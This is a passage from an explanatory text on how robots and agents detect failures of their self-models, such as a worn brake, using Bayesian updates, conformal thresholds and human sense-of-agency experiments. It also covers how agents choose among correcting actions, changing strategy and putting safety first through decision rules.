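For a stop of 0.60 m, the ratio is $e^2$, or 7.39. The robot initially assigns wear a probability of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. One stop of 0.60 m raises the probability to about 0.069, a second raises it to 0.355 and a third to 0.803. A stop of 0.55 m would leave the probability unchanged, because it is equally likely with either brake. A stop of 0.50 m would exactly cancel one of 0.60 m. A single stop of 0.65 m would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.355.

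This calculation is closely related to the cumulative sum, which, in Bourazas's derivation, adds up the logarithms of the same ratios but starts again whenever the total falls below zero. Bayes' rule in this simple form never starts again, so after ten stops of 0.50 m the robot would be so sure its brake was sound that it would need thirteen stops of 0.60 m to reach a probability of 0.803 that the brake was worn. The calculation also treats the brake as either worn or sound for the whole period, but a real brake can wear out between stops. Designers can correct this by adding a small chance of new wear before each stop, which keeps the robot from becoming almost certain that the brake is sound.

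The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one brake in a thousand were worn, the same three stops would give a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.803. A robot can estimate the starting probability from its fleet's maintenance records, if there are any, but for a new design the estimate may be little more than a guess.

### Comparing several models

Before acting, an agent can check whether its predictions are likely to be reliable by comparing the outputs of several forward models. Designers train these models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Their predictions tend to agree for actions that the data cover well and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a robot has five models, and their predicted stopping distances range from 0.49 to 0.51 m for an ordinary load but from 0.60 to 1.10 m for a very heavy one. The robot then has good reason to distrust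 its predictions for the heavy load, even though it has never tried to carry it.

Disagreement among the same five models would not reveal a worn brake, because they all learned from a robot whose brake worked. The models disagree more when an action is less familiar, and an ordinary stop is familiar even when its result has changed. *Physical AI* similarly notes that learned monitors that predict failures give earlier warnings, but only as far as the learned model is accurate.

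Models that represent different faults are more useful for diagnosis. If one model describes the robot with a sound brake and another describes it with a worn brake, the robot can look for an action for which their predictions differ. At very low speed, the two might predict almost the same stopping distance, so the robot would learn little from a test at that speed.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

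*Conformal prediction* sets an alarm threshold from recorded errors without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Designers record the sizes of $n$ errors from a robot that is working properly and choose a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 recorded stops and a rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest error. If the next stop takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, the chance that its error exceeds the threshold is at most 5 per cent. Matching the false-alarm rate of the three-standard-deviation test would require at least 370 recorded stops.

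This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults, so a worn brake could produce errors just below the threshold indefinitely. The guarantee is also an average, so the robot might raise false alarms on most heavy loads and almost none on light ones. It no longer holds when conditions change, so a new floor surface could trigger alarms as easily as a worn brake. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes an inspection system that uses conformal thresholds to separate successes, known kinds of failure and cases unlike anything in its data. The last category is valuable because the agent doesn't have to classify every surprise as a fault that someone anticipated.

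### Faults that make the errors smaller

A fault can shrink prediction errors. Suppose the warehouse robot's self-model were slightly wrong from the start and predicted stops of 0.56 m. The average stop would be 0.06 m shorter than predicted with a sound brake and 0.04 m longer with a worn one. A monitor that tracked only the size of the error would therefore record an improvement when the brake wore out.

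Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, show that this can happen with learned forward models. These models make errors even when the hardware is sound, and a fault may cancel some of them. A weakened motor also moves the robot less, and smaller movements are easier to predict. Their method, ACTUS, therefore looks at the direction of the error as well as its size. It starts from a list of ways in which the hardware might distort commands, for example by rotating or weakening them, and calculates how each would shift the model's predictions. For small distortions, the prediction error is roughly

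$$r = J\delta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the amount of each distortion, $J$ is how far the prediction moves per unit of distortion, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's own error. ACTUS computes the score $J^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$, where $\Sigma$ describes the normal spread of $\varepsilon$. This keeps the part of the error that a listed distortion could have caused and discards most of the rest. The method then adds up the scores over time and tests whether $\delta$ could still be zero.

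Li and colleagues tried 254 distortions in simulation. Their score separated faulty runs from normal ones better than the total error did, by up to 0.38 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a real robot arm, it also detected an offset in the base joint that the joint sensors did not show. But ACTUS tests for a particular family of distortions and can miss a fault that moves the predictions in some other direction.

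Li and colleagues prove that if part of the model's error stays constant throughout a session, the agent cannot detect a fault smaller than the normal variation between sessions, however many readings it takes. For instance, if the condition of a warehouse floor changes a robot's stopping distance by a few centimetres from day to day, measuring more stops in one day will not reveal brake wear that has a smaller effect. A reference measurement from the same session solves this problem, and the warehouse could get one by sending a robot with a newly inspected brake over the same floor.

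### Telling a worn brake from a wet floor or a bad sensor

An alarm shows that predictions and readings no longer match, but not why. The robot reached its figure of 0.803 by assuming that only a worn brake could lengthen a stop. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the floor is wet, and that a wet floor also lengthens stops to 0.60 m. After three stops of 0.60 m, the probability is about 0.446 for a worn brake, 0.446 for a wet floor and 0.108 for neither. Further stops in the same place will make the robot surer that something is wrong, but will not make either explanation more probable than the other.

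To tell a worn brake from a wet floor, the robot needs an action whose expected result differs between the two. If it moves to a floor it knows to be dry and again takes 0.60 m to stop, the probability of a worn brake rises to about 0.86 and that of a wet floor falls to 0.12. The table lists the expected results of four such checks in clear-cut cases.

| Cause of the long stop | Repeat a slow stop in the same place | Measure the stop with a second sensor | Stop on another floor | Turn on the spot |
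|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Usually normal | Sensors agree | Usually normal | Normal |
| Worn brake | Long again | Sensors agree | Long again | Normal |
| Wet floor | Long again | Sensors agree | Normal | Wheels may slip |
| Faulty distance sensor | Appears long again | Sensors disagree | Appears long again | Normal if another sensor measures the turn |

A slow test would miss a brake fault that appears only at full speed or with a heavy load. An intermittent fault may disappear during the test and return afterwards. The test also has to be harmless under every explanation the robot hasn't ruled out, so the robot should have enough clear floor for the longest plausible stop.

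The second sensor must not share the weakness of the first. Two sensors that count wheel turns will both give the same wrong reading during a skid. If two independent sensors disagree, the robot still has to find out which one is faulty, perhaps by driving to a marker whose position it knows.

An agent can use its record of past attempts to tell whether it has lost an ability or has always overestimated it. A robot with a damaged gripper will have lifted crates successfully before it began to fail, whereas a robot that was never strong enough for a certain crate will have failed to lift it from the first attempt. The second robot can confirm this by trying lighter crates, which is more informative than trying the same one again.

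The largest error doesn't always point to the faulty part. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* (2025) describes a robot arm whose fifth joint locked 10 degrees from its intended angle. The arm picked up an object but put it down in the wrong place, and the joint-by-joint errors correctly pointed to the fifth joint. In another example, with a more serious fault, the system detected a problem, but the errors pointed to the wrong joint. A serious fault probably disturbs the movement of healthy joints too, so a robot should confirm its diagnosis by moving the joints separately when that is safe.

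Merging the evidence into one alarm makes diagnosis harder. In one test, Or used a monitor that took the highest of several warning signals. The monitor ranked disturbed recordings above normal ones 95.7 per cent of the time, less often than prediction error alone did. It also obscured whether a planned movement contradicted the forward model or was merely unusual. For this reason, Or keeps a log of the separate signals alongside the alarm. Some robots use a language model to explain such records. The explanation may be plausible but wrong, so the agent should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

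### Why success is a poor sign of control

Counting successes is much easier than monitoring predictions, but an agent can succeed without being in control. If a separate collision-avoidance system overrides the warehouse robot's worst commands, the robot may complete every delivery while its self-model gets steadily less accurate. Experiments with people show that good results can easily hide a loss of control.

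In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, the computer secretly helped: whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, it ignored any command that would have turned the dot away. It ignored 31.5 per cent of commands at 100 milliseconds, 43.5 per cent at 400 and 50.4 per cent at 700, so the students' actual control fell by about 42 per cent on average. Yet at the two longer delays, students reached the square faster with the help and rated their control higher. At the shortest delay, the help made no significant difference to either. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect.

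The students still compared commands with results to some extent. With help and a delay of 400 milliseconds, they performed at least as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control. Wen and colleagues conclude that people rely more on success as a sign of control when the link between command and result is hard to judge. The ratings can also be read more charitably, because the computer ignored only mistaken commands, so the dot moved more as the students wanted despite following fewer of their commands.

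That distinction is central to a dispute about where the sense of agency comes from. On the comparator account, people feel in control when the result matches what they predicted from their own movement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi et al., 2025) argues that the result only has to match the goal. The two accounts usually agree, because people mostly predict that they will get what they are aiming for. They differ when someone makes a bad movement but seems to succeed, or a good one but seems to fail.

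Schreiner and colleagues created these cases in two experiments with 16 people each. Participants moved a pen across a tablet to hit a target on a screen, with their arm covered and the cursor hidden. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour. Their ratings depended on the colour, and whether the movement had been accurate made little or no difference. Under the comparator account, someone who missed should instead have felt more responsible after a truthful red than after a false green.

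A defender of the comparator account could say that people's predictions are too rough to register a near miss. Schreiner and colleagues found the same pattern with larger misses in their second experiment, and they reply that predictions too rough to register a clear miss would be a poor basis for feeling in control. Their results can't rule out a self-serving bias, because people may like to take credit for hits and disown misses. They also didn't ask participants whether they had noticed their mistakes. Instead, they asked about responsibility for a colour, which may have led them to think more about the outcome than about the movement.

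In *Am I in control?*, Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) asked people directly about their control over steering and found a different balance between the effects of noise and feedback. The 48 participants analysed steered a spaceship along a winding path while the computer added a small or large amount of noise to their key presses. After each run of about five seconds, they won four cents, lost two cents or saw a neutral grey circle. They believed this feedback reflected their steering, but the two were unrelated. Losses lowered their ratings of control and wins raised them, but only by about 0.008 on the transformed scale used in the analysis. The larger noise lowered ratings by 0.13, though this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval from −0.35 to −0.01). Contrary to what Giersiepen and colleagues expected, people did not rely more on the false feedback when their steering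 was noisier.

People seem to use both kinds of evidence, in proportions that depend on the task and the question. A designer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because it concerns what people feel, and a robot can record its prediction errors separately from its successes.

Heinrich studied how ratings of control change over time. In his third study, 26 people steered a spaceship through four zones per run, where a steady drift pushed the ship sideways and the controls stopped working. They had to predict the drift and line up the ship in advance. They rated how well they expected to do before each run and how much control they had felt after it. Ratings of control were higher when people had expected to do well and when they got through more zones, and lower after a crash. Each rating also predicted how well they expected to do next time. Heinrich modelled the new rating as a weighted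 average,

$$\text{rating} = \frac{p + w e}{1 + w},$$

where $p$ is the prior expectation, $e$ is the evidence from the latest run and $w$ is the weight that a person gives to that evidence. Neither success rates nor personality scores explained why the weight differed so much between people. The model's predictions were off by 0.87 points on average on a seven-point scale. It also failed to follow some abrupt changes, such as when people gave much more weight to a successful run that came after a crash.

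These results don't establish Heinrich's view that the sense of control reflects the accuracy of predictions. His formula uses how far the ship got and whether it crashed as evidence, and he acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish expected results from surprising ones. His findings therefore fit the comparator account and the goal-matching account equally well. An experiment to separate the two would need runs in which people correctly predicted a crash or got through by luck.

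An agent could also measure control by the range of outcomes it can bring about. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) had 71 people choose between virtual rooms that differed in how many places the participants could reach and how reliably. A measure of this kind best explained the choices of 50 participants. The measure doesn't depend on past success, but it assumes that the agent already knows what its actions do. If a robot computed it from an outdated self-model, its score would stay just as high after its brake wore out.

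## Correcting the action, changing the strategy or changing the goal

An agent that detects a failure can correct its actions, try another way to reach the same goal, or switch to a different goal. Which of these is enough depends on how its actions have gone wrong.

Suppose again that the warehouse robot makes a successful delivery if it stops within 0.10 m of a mark. If brake wear lengthens its stopping distance from 0.50 m to 0.60 m, the robot can brake 0.10 m earlier and still succeed about 95 per cent of the time, as it did with a sound brake. If instead the brake becomes erratic, and the standard deviation of the stopping distance grows from 0.05 m to 0.20 m, only about 38 per cent of deliveries will succeed. Braking earlier doesn't help, because the robot can't tell whether the next stop will be long or short. It needs another strategy, such as driving at half speed. Stopping distance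 grows roughly with the square of speed, so the distance and its spread both shrink to about a quarter, and the success rate returns to about 95 per cent. If the brake sometimes fails completely, driving slowly makes a collision less severe but doesn't make the robot stop. The robot may then have to give up the delivery and aim only to stay out of people's way.

Most experiments on this choice come from a group in Germany around Stefan Kopp and Nele Russwinkel, which uses variants of one spaceship game. Their results therefore support one another less than results from unrelated groups would.

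### When a correction is enough

*Using Eye Movements to Understand Sense of Control in Situated Action* (Heinrich, Österdiekhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines how people cope with different disturbances. Participants steered a falling spaceship past obstacles to a finish line, and a crash ended the run. While they held down a key, the ship moved 6 pixels sideways in every frame. In some runs the computer varied the size of these steps at random, and in some it also pushed the ship sideways by 3 pixels a frame, in sections that a red bar signalled in advance. After each run, participants rated their control from 1 to 7.

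In the first experiment, with 27 people, the announced push had no significant effect on how often they finished or how much control they felt. Random variation lowered both when its standard deviation was 6 pixels, as large as the step. In another experiment, with 26 people, the researchers removed some of the red bars that warned of a push but kept the push. Felt control fell by 0.69 points and the odds of finishing fell by roughly 60 per cent. Part of this decline may have come from the extra pushes, since these runs had eight and the comparison runs had four. But announced pushes had made no significant difference in the first experiment, so the missing warning probably mattered too.

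So people could offset a push if they knew it was coming and had enough steering left to counter it. A 3-pixel push leaves only 3 pixels a frame for moving against it, half the usual amount. In the layouts with the most obstacles, even an announced push lowered people's sense of control, perhaps because they needed the lost half to dodge. Similarly, a robot that brakes earlier to make up for a worn brake can stop at its mark again, but it still needs an extra 0.10 m to stop for someone who steps out in front of it.

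Heinrich and colleagues also looked for the point at which correction stops working. They gave six people random variation of 3, 6, 9 and 12 pixels. Only the two higher levels significantly affected how often people finished. People's sense of control dropped significantly only between 6 and 9 pixels. Heinrich and colleagues interpret this as a threshold beyond which people can no longer compensate. The location of the threshold is uncertain because the sample was tiny and 6 pixels had already done harm in the first experiment.

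### A fast layer and a slow layer

Kahl and colleagues built a simulated agent with one layer for correcting movements and another for changing strategy when corrections stop working. The agent plays a similar game, in which a ship descends at a fixed speed and has to avoid walls and obstacles. The fast layer moves the ship. When a movement differs from its prediction, it infers that a force is pushing the ship and shifts its aim to compensate. The slow layer sets where the ship should head, for example towards the middle of the level.

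Both layers keep an estimate of how well they are in control. After each movement, the fast layer updates its estimate $s^{\text{low}}$ by

$$s^{\text{low}}_t = s^{\text{low}}_{t-1} + K\,(p_t - s^{\text{low}}_{t-1}).$$

Here $p_t$ is the likelihood of the observed movement, given the intended one. It is the height of a bell curve centred on the intended movement, so it falls as the two move apart. The gain $K$ sets how far each new movement shifts the estimate. The slow layer's estimate $s^{\text{high}}$ changes every 50 milliseconds, in steps of 0.1:

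$$s^{\text{high}}_t = s^{\text{high}}_{t-1} + \begin{cases} +0.1 & \text{if } s^{\text{low}}_t > s^{\text{high}}_{t-1} \\ -0.1 & \text{if } s^{\text{low}}_t < s^{\text{high}}_{t-1} - 0.1 \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the slow estimate falls below a fixed threshold, the agent picks a new heading from a list of available ones. It then stops monitoring for 300 milliseconds to give the new heading time to take effect.

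Suppose both estimates are 0.8, and the gain and threshold are both 0.5. A disturbance to the steering then lowers the likelihood to 0.2, where it stays. The fast layer actually updates more often, but if both layers update together, the estimates change as follows.

| Time after the disturbance | Fast estimate | Slow estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 50 ms | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 100 ms | 0.35 | 0.6 |
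| 150 ms | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| 200 ms | 0.2375 | 0.4 |

The slow estimate reaches the threshold at the third step and drops below it at the fourth, so the agent changes its heading after 200 milliseconds. If the likelihood had fallen for only one step and then returned to 0.8, the slow estimate would have dropped to 0.7 and recovered to 0.8 by the third step, and the agent would have left that bump to the fast layer.

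The threshold is hard to choose. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent in this example would never change its heading, however long the disturbance lasted. The slow estimate would stop at 0.3, because the fast estimate approaches 0.2 from above and so never falls more than 0.1 below the slow one. The height of the bell curve also depends on how wide the designers make it, so a threshold that works for one width may be useless for another.

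Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations on six short levels, some with drift that the agent could see coming and some with hidden or random drift. On each level they ran the fast layer alone, and then both layers with every combination of gain and threshold, each set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In these runs the gain also set the balance between the two layers. A low gain favoured the slow layer's strategy, and a high gain the fast layer's corrections. The balanced setting of 0.5 gave the fewest crashes. A higher threshold led to more changes of strategy but not to fewer crashes. Each combination had only one run per level, so small differences between settings could be luck, and Kahl and colleagues don't analyse them in detail.

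The agent's estimates of control were usually higher after a change of strategy than before it, and higher thresholds raised them overall, but the number of crashes did not change. The fast estimate measures how closely the ship follows its intended path, even if that path leads into a wall. An agent that changes strategy to raise its estimate of control may therefore become better at predicting its own actions without becoming safer.

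Changing strategy also takes time. In one run, the agent tried several headings in quick succession as it approached the last obstacle, and crashed. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses agents that switch from a simple feedback controller to a planner when their predicted tracking error passes a threshold. The stability of such a system depends on how often it switches, how long each switch takes, and how the two interact. The 300-millisecond pause in the spaceship agent prevents it from switching too fast, but if the new heading is just as bad, the agent can't replace it until the pause ends.

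### Finding another way to the same goal

Kahl and colleagues call each heading an "action goal", but all the headings serve the one goal of not crashing, so an agent that switches headings is changing its strategy. The change helps only if the new strategy doesn't depend on whatever made the old one fail.

*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that can easily get this wrong. The agent divides control between a planner, which uses a forward model, and habits learned from past rewards. It measures the planner's error as the distance between the predicted and actual next states, divided by the largest possible distance. If the model has no prediction for an action, the error counts as 1. For the habits, it measures how far rewards differ from what it expected. It then gives more control to whichever has been more reliable.

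Relying on habits works well when the forward model is poor because the agent hasn't explored enough. It works less well after a self-model failure, because the agent learned its habits before its body changed. A robot that habitually brakes 0.50 m before its mark will overshoot with a worn brake, just as its planner would. Its reward errors would eventually expose the bad habit, but only after some bad deliveries. Driving at half speed is better for the robot with the erratic brake because it makes the brake matter less.

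People don't always adjust their strategy when circumstances change. In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026) had 22 people steer a moving platform along narrow, medium and wide roads while random forces disturbed it. When the road became wider or narrower, they mostly kept correcting their steering as before. On the wide road this kept them within the edges more of the time, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a preference for robustness over efficiency. The experiment changed the road's width, not the effect of steering, so it doesn't show what people do when their own actions become unreliable. But it suggests that a strategy that leaves a margin for error needs changing less often.

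### Whether people leave a task they can't control

People can change strategy without changing their goal, so researchers have to give them two goals to find out whether they switch between goals when they feel less in control. In *Sense of Control in Dynamic Multitasking*, Österdiekhoff, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) had 28 people each control two falling spaceships, shown on separate monitors. One ship had to dodge asteroids and the other had to collect them. People could see and steer only one ship at a time and pressed a key to switch, while the other ship kept falling.

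Each person played eight blocks of three trials, and each trial lasted about 47 seconds. In half the blocks, the computer added random noise to the steering of both ships. The number of asteroids also varied. After every block, people rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt over each ship and over the two together.

Noise lowered felt control by about 0.7 points for dodging and 1.1 points for collecting. The figure for dodging needs some caution, because the statistical model behind it did not converge. More asteroids lowered felt control too. A harder collecting task also made people feel less in control of dodging, but a harder dodging task did not significantly affect how they felt about collecting. People's overall ratings followed from their ratings of the two ships:

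$$\text{overall} = 0.215 + 0.422 \times \text{dodging} + 0.473 \times \text{collecting}.$$

Someone who rated dodging 5 and collecting 3 would thus be expected to give an overall rating of 3.7. The points people won had no significant effect on that rating, unlike the false wins and losses in the experiment by Giersiepen and colleagues.

Overall felt control did not correlate significantly with the number of switches or with the share of time people spent on each task, although Österdiekhoff and colleagues had predicted that it would correlate with switching. In blocks where people scored more points, they switched more (a correlation of 0.43) and spent more of their time collecting (0.44). In an exploratory analysis, felt control over collecting correlated weakly with the number of switches (0.16), but felt control over dodging did not correlate with it.

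These results don't rule out that a loss of control influences switching. People gave their ratings at the end of each three-trial block, so a brief loss of control might have made someone switch but hardly changed the rating. The noise also affected both ships at once, so it gave people no reason to prefer one. The reported p-values fit an analysis that treats all 224 blocks as independent, although each person contributed eight. The correlations therefore mix differences between people with changes within the same person, and only the within-person changes would show what someone does when her control drops.

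Dodging resembles a safety goal and collecting resembles a task goal, but nobody in the study had a reason to put dodging first. The researchers scaled the points so that each task could bring in anything from −100 to 100, to stop people from favouring one for its reward. A crash did not end the trial, and people could make up for it by collecting asteroids on the other screen. The two ships flew in separate worlds, so the goals competed for attention but never called for opposite movements of the same ship. The study therefore cannot show what people would do if a crash were far worse than a missed asteroid.

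### An agent that attends to whatever it controls least

Two years later, Österdiekhoff, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) gave the switching problem to an artificial agent in *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning*. This time both ships collected asteroids, 14 in an easy task and 30 in a hard one. The agent had a part for each ship and a manager that selected, every five frames, which part could act. Each part had learned to steer in 10 million practice steps. The unattended ship flew straight down.

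The agent's measure of control has two parts. One is how predictable its actions are. If the ship should have reached position $\hat{x}$ and is actually at $x$, the error is

$$E = \tanh\!\left(\frac{|x - \hat{x}|}{2}\right),$$

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and close to 1 when the ship is four or more units off. The other part is how much the ship needs steering. The agent uses its forward model to simulate two futures, one in which a trained agent steers and one in which nobody does. It adds up the rewards in each, counting every further step 10 per cent less than the one before. The need for control is

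$$N = \min\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{steered}} - R_{\text{unattended}}}{100},\; 1\right),$$

and the sense of control is

$$C = 1 - \frac{E + N}{2}.$$

If the ship ends up 2 units from where the model predicted, $E$ is 0.76. With a need for control of 0.3, $C$ is 0.47. If the prediction had been right, $C$ would have been 0.85. The agent can't measure control over the ship it isn't watching, so it lowers the last measured value by 0.1 at each decision until it reaches zero.

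Österdiekhoff and colleagues included the need for control because a fully predictable situation can still demand constant steering. But $C$ averages the two parts, so an agent that records only $C$ can't distinguish some situations that call for different responses after a self-model failure. A ship that responds exactly as predicted in a dense asteroid field can score 0.5, and so can one that hardly responds as predicted in empty space. The agent should pay attention and steer in the dense field, but in empty space it has time to find out what is wrong with its steering.

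The manager can use the measure as information, as a source of reward, or as both. When the measure serves as a reward, the manager gains a point for choosing the ship with the lower sense of control and loses a point for choosing the other. The researchers compared four versions of the manager on two easy tasks without noise. The version without the measure collected 70 per cent of the asteroids. The version that used it only as information collected 52 per cent, the one that used it only as a reward collected 68 per cent, and the one that used it as both collected 82 per cent. A steering agent with a single easy ship collected 92 per cent without noise and 90 per cent with it. With a single hard ship, it collected 80 per cent without noise and 76 per cent with it.

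The researchers then tested ten combinations of difficulty and noise, comparing the full version with the one lacking the measure, a simple agent that switched at every opportunity, and 23 people who played each combination twice. The noise was random with an average of zero, and the forward model did not account for it. The table gives the share of time spent on task one and the average number of switches per trial. In every combination, the simple agent split its time equally between the tasks and switched 94 times per trial.

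| Tasks one and two | Noise | Time on task one: people | Without measure | With measure | Switches: people | Without measure | With measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, easy | None | 49% | 47% | 50% | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Easy, easy | Task one | 50% | 43% | 59% | 23 | 25 | 46 |
| Easy, easy | Both | 48% | 32% | 50% | 23 | 21 | 39 |
| Easy, hard | None | 42% | 49% | 40% | 20 | 22 | 44 |
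| Easy, hard | Easy task | 45% | 32% | 49% | 19 | 21 | 39 |
| Easy, hard | Hard task | 44% | 47% | 24% | 20 | 16 | 26 |
| Easy, hard | Both | 40% | 44% | 34% | 18 | 14 | 27 |
| Hard, hard | None | 51% | 41% | 50% | 18 | 32 | 38 |
| Hard, hard | Task one | 50% | 57% | 65% | 16 | 28 | 27 |
| Hard, hard | Both | 49% | 54% | 49% | 16 | 28 | 24 |

The agent with the measure collected a larger share of the asteroids than its rivals in most combinations, and did best on the easier ones. It had no clear advantage over the simple agent when noise affected both tasks and at least one was hard. Österdiekhoff and colleagues think its sense of control was always low in these cases, which made it harder to learn when to switch.

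The comparison with people is less informative. People need a moment to reorient themselves after each switch, whereas the agents could steer at once. There were also only 46 human trials for each combination, compared with 100 for each agent, and people may have tired over the 20 trials.

The formula explains much of the agent's behaviour. When there is no noise and no asteroid in sight, the attended ship scores 1 and the other has fallen to 0.9, so the manager gains by switching. The agent did switch at every opportunity in empty stretches, while the version without the measure never did. In a busy stretch, the attended ship might stay at 0.5. If the other ship last scored 0.9, its estimate takes five decisions to fall below 0.5.

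The manager receives both ships' estimates and earns its reward for choosing the lower one, so a hand-written rule to attend to the ship with the lower estimate might do just as well. This setup would also explain why the manager needed only 10,000 training steps, against 1.3 million for managers that learned from the steering rewards. Österdiekhoff and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their results show that the measure contains useful information, but it's less clear how much the learning added.

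Attending to whatever is least under control can also backfire. When one task was hard and the noise affected only that task, the agent spent 76 per cent of its time on it but did no better than either the simple agent or the version without the measure. More attention helps if a ship only needs steering, but if the steering is unreliable, the agent may achieve more with the ship that still responds to it.

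The experiment shows that a sense of control can improve how an agent divides its attention. Both tasks involved collecting, so it doesn't show an agent putting safety first, and the same rule could make an agent neglect safety. If a robot had trouble gripping parcels but could easily keep an aisle clear, the rule would send it to the parcels, where it has less control, even if a blocked aisle would be far more dangerous than a late delivery. To prioritize safety, the designers would also have to make the rule account for how much harm a lapse in each task could do.

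### When the agent runs out of strategies

Of the three responses, researchers have studied changing the goal least. The agent by Kahl and colleagues removes each failed strategy from its list of strategies, and when the list is empty, it refills it with the same ones. They point out that the agent can then loop endlessly through strategies that don't work. They propose that an empty list should instead make the agent's sense of control collapse, which would prompt it to consider goals it had ruled out or to explore what its actions now do. They also suggest that a robot with a low sense of control could tell its human partner, switch to a safer mode or ask for help. They did not build any of this, and their simulated ship has no safer mode because it never stops falling.

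There is weak evidence that people shift towards safer aims when their steering becomes unreliable. When Heinrich and colleagues added mild noise in the experiment with six people, participants looking well ahead of the ship looked at points further from the nearest obstacle. The researchers take this to mean that participants had chosen paths that were more likely to succeed. But stronger noise did not increase the distance further, the first experiment found no such effect, and gaze is only indirect evidence of where people mean to go.

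It seems natural for an agent to try corrections first, then other strategies, and to change its goal only when those have failed. This order roughly matches Pacherie's account of how people respond. It makes sense when failed attempts do little harm, as in a game where a crash loses a few points or one run, but less sense for the warehouse robot, which has a 1 per cent chance of a collision on each full-speed delivery with a worn brake. If the robot tries five routes at full speed before concluding that none of them works, the chance of at least one collision is about 4.9 per cent. The expected loss is about 490 units at 10,000 units per collision, while each delivery is worth only 10 units.

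A robot that is already standing still should change its goal first. It can put the delivery aside, work out a correction or a slower route, and resume the delivery if it finds one. The change of goal is then temporary, and the robot looks for a new strategy while mistakes do little harm. A pilot with a damaged rudder can't do this, because the aircraft has to keep flying while she works out which controls still respond.

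## Turning the ranking into a decision rule

Putting safety first does not yet tell the warehouse robot how fast to drive. Once it has worked out a probability $p$ that its brake is worn, it needs a rule that combines $p$ with the chance of a collision and the cost of delay, and picks one of its three actions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare three such rules. If $C(a)$ is what action $a$ costs the task and $R(a)$ is its chance of causing harm, the agent solves one of these problems:

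$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{weighted sum:}\quad & \min_a \; C(a) + \lambda R(a)\\
\text{cap:}\quad & \min_a \; C(a) \;\text{ subject to } R(a) \le \delta\\
\text{strict ranking:}\quad & \operatorname{lex\,min}_a \; \big(R(a),\, C(a)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of it. In the last line, the agent minimises the risk and considers the task only to break ties. For the robot, $R$ is $0.01p$ at full speed, $0.001p$ when slow and 0 when stopped, and $C$ is 0, 2 and 10 respectively.

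### Putting a price on harm

A collision counts as a loss of 10,000 units, so with a weighted sum the expected loss of a delivery is $100p$ at full speed, $2 + 10p$ when slow and 10 when stopped. The robot therefore slows down when $p$ is above 0.022 and stops when it is above 0.8. In the earlier example, three stops of 0.60 m each raised $p$ to 0.069, 0.355 and then 0.803, so the robot would slow down after the first and stay stopped after the third.

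Under this rule, the robot's choice depends on the value of the task. If forfeiting the delivery meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the robot would keep delivering slowly even if it knew that its brake was worn, because the expected loss from doing so is only 12. But the choice also depends heavily on the loss assigned to a collision. At 5,000 units the robot would never stop, and at 100,000 it would stop whenever $p$ exceeded 0.08.

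When an agent learns from recorded data, increasing the penalty for unsafe behavior doesn't always make it safer. *LexiSafe* (2026) reports a test with separate penalties for crashing and speeding. Raising the weight on crashing while holding the weight on speeding at 1 did not reliably reduce violations. No weight made the agent as safe as one trained in phases, which first reduced the more important penalty, then the other, and only then improved its reward. The right weights also varied with the task and the contents of the data.

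Designers can make the penalty for a collision rise with the robot's doubt about its self-model, $p$. If the penalty were $10{,}000 \times (1 + 10p)$, the robot would slow above $p = 0.019$ and stop above $p = 0.24$. This counts the same doubt twice, because the expected penalty already rises with $p$ when the penalty is fixed. Counting it twice makes sense if the robot tends to underestimate $p$ or the chance of a collision. Otherwise, the robot gives up deliveries that are worth making by its own estimates.

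*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) varies the weight on information instead. Its agent maximises

$$R_{\text{task}} + \alpha \cdot \text{information gain} - \lambda \cdot R_{\text{risk}}.$$

When the agent's uncertainty is below a lower threshold, it pursues its task. Above an upper threshold, it mainly tries to gain information. For the warehouse robot, that could mean making a test stop on clear floor before the next delivery. This avoids the double counting, but the agent still has to gather the information through its own actions, so the risk term has to be roughly right.

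### Strict ranking

Shakerinava and colleagues derive strict ranking from an axiom they call Safety First. It says that adding any chance of an unsafe outcome to a safe prospect, however small, makes it worse than every prospect with no such chance. No finite penalty for unsafe outcomes can produce these preferences. They violate continuity, an axiom of standard utility theory which says that for any outcome between the best and the worst, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that drops only this axiom can still maximise expected utility, but its utilities are lists of numbers, compared by their first entries, with later entries used only to break ties.

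Under a strict ranking, the robot stops whenever $p$ is above zero. Updating with Bayes' rule never brings $p$ to exactly zero, so the robot never delivers anything. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict rankings suit only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and that such objectives may be uncommon.

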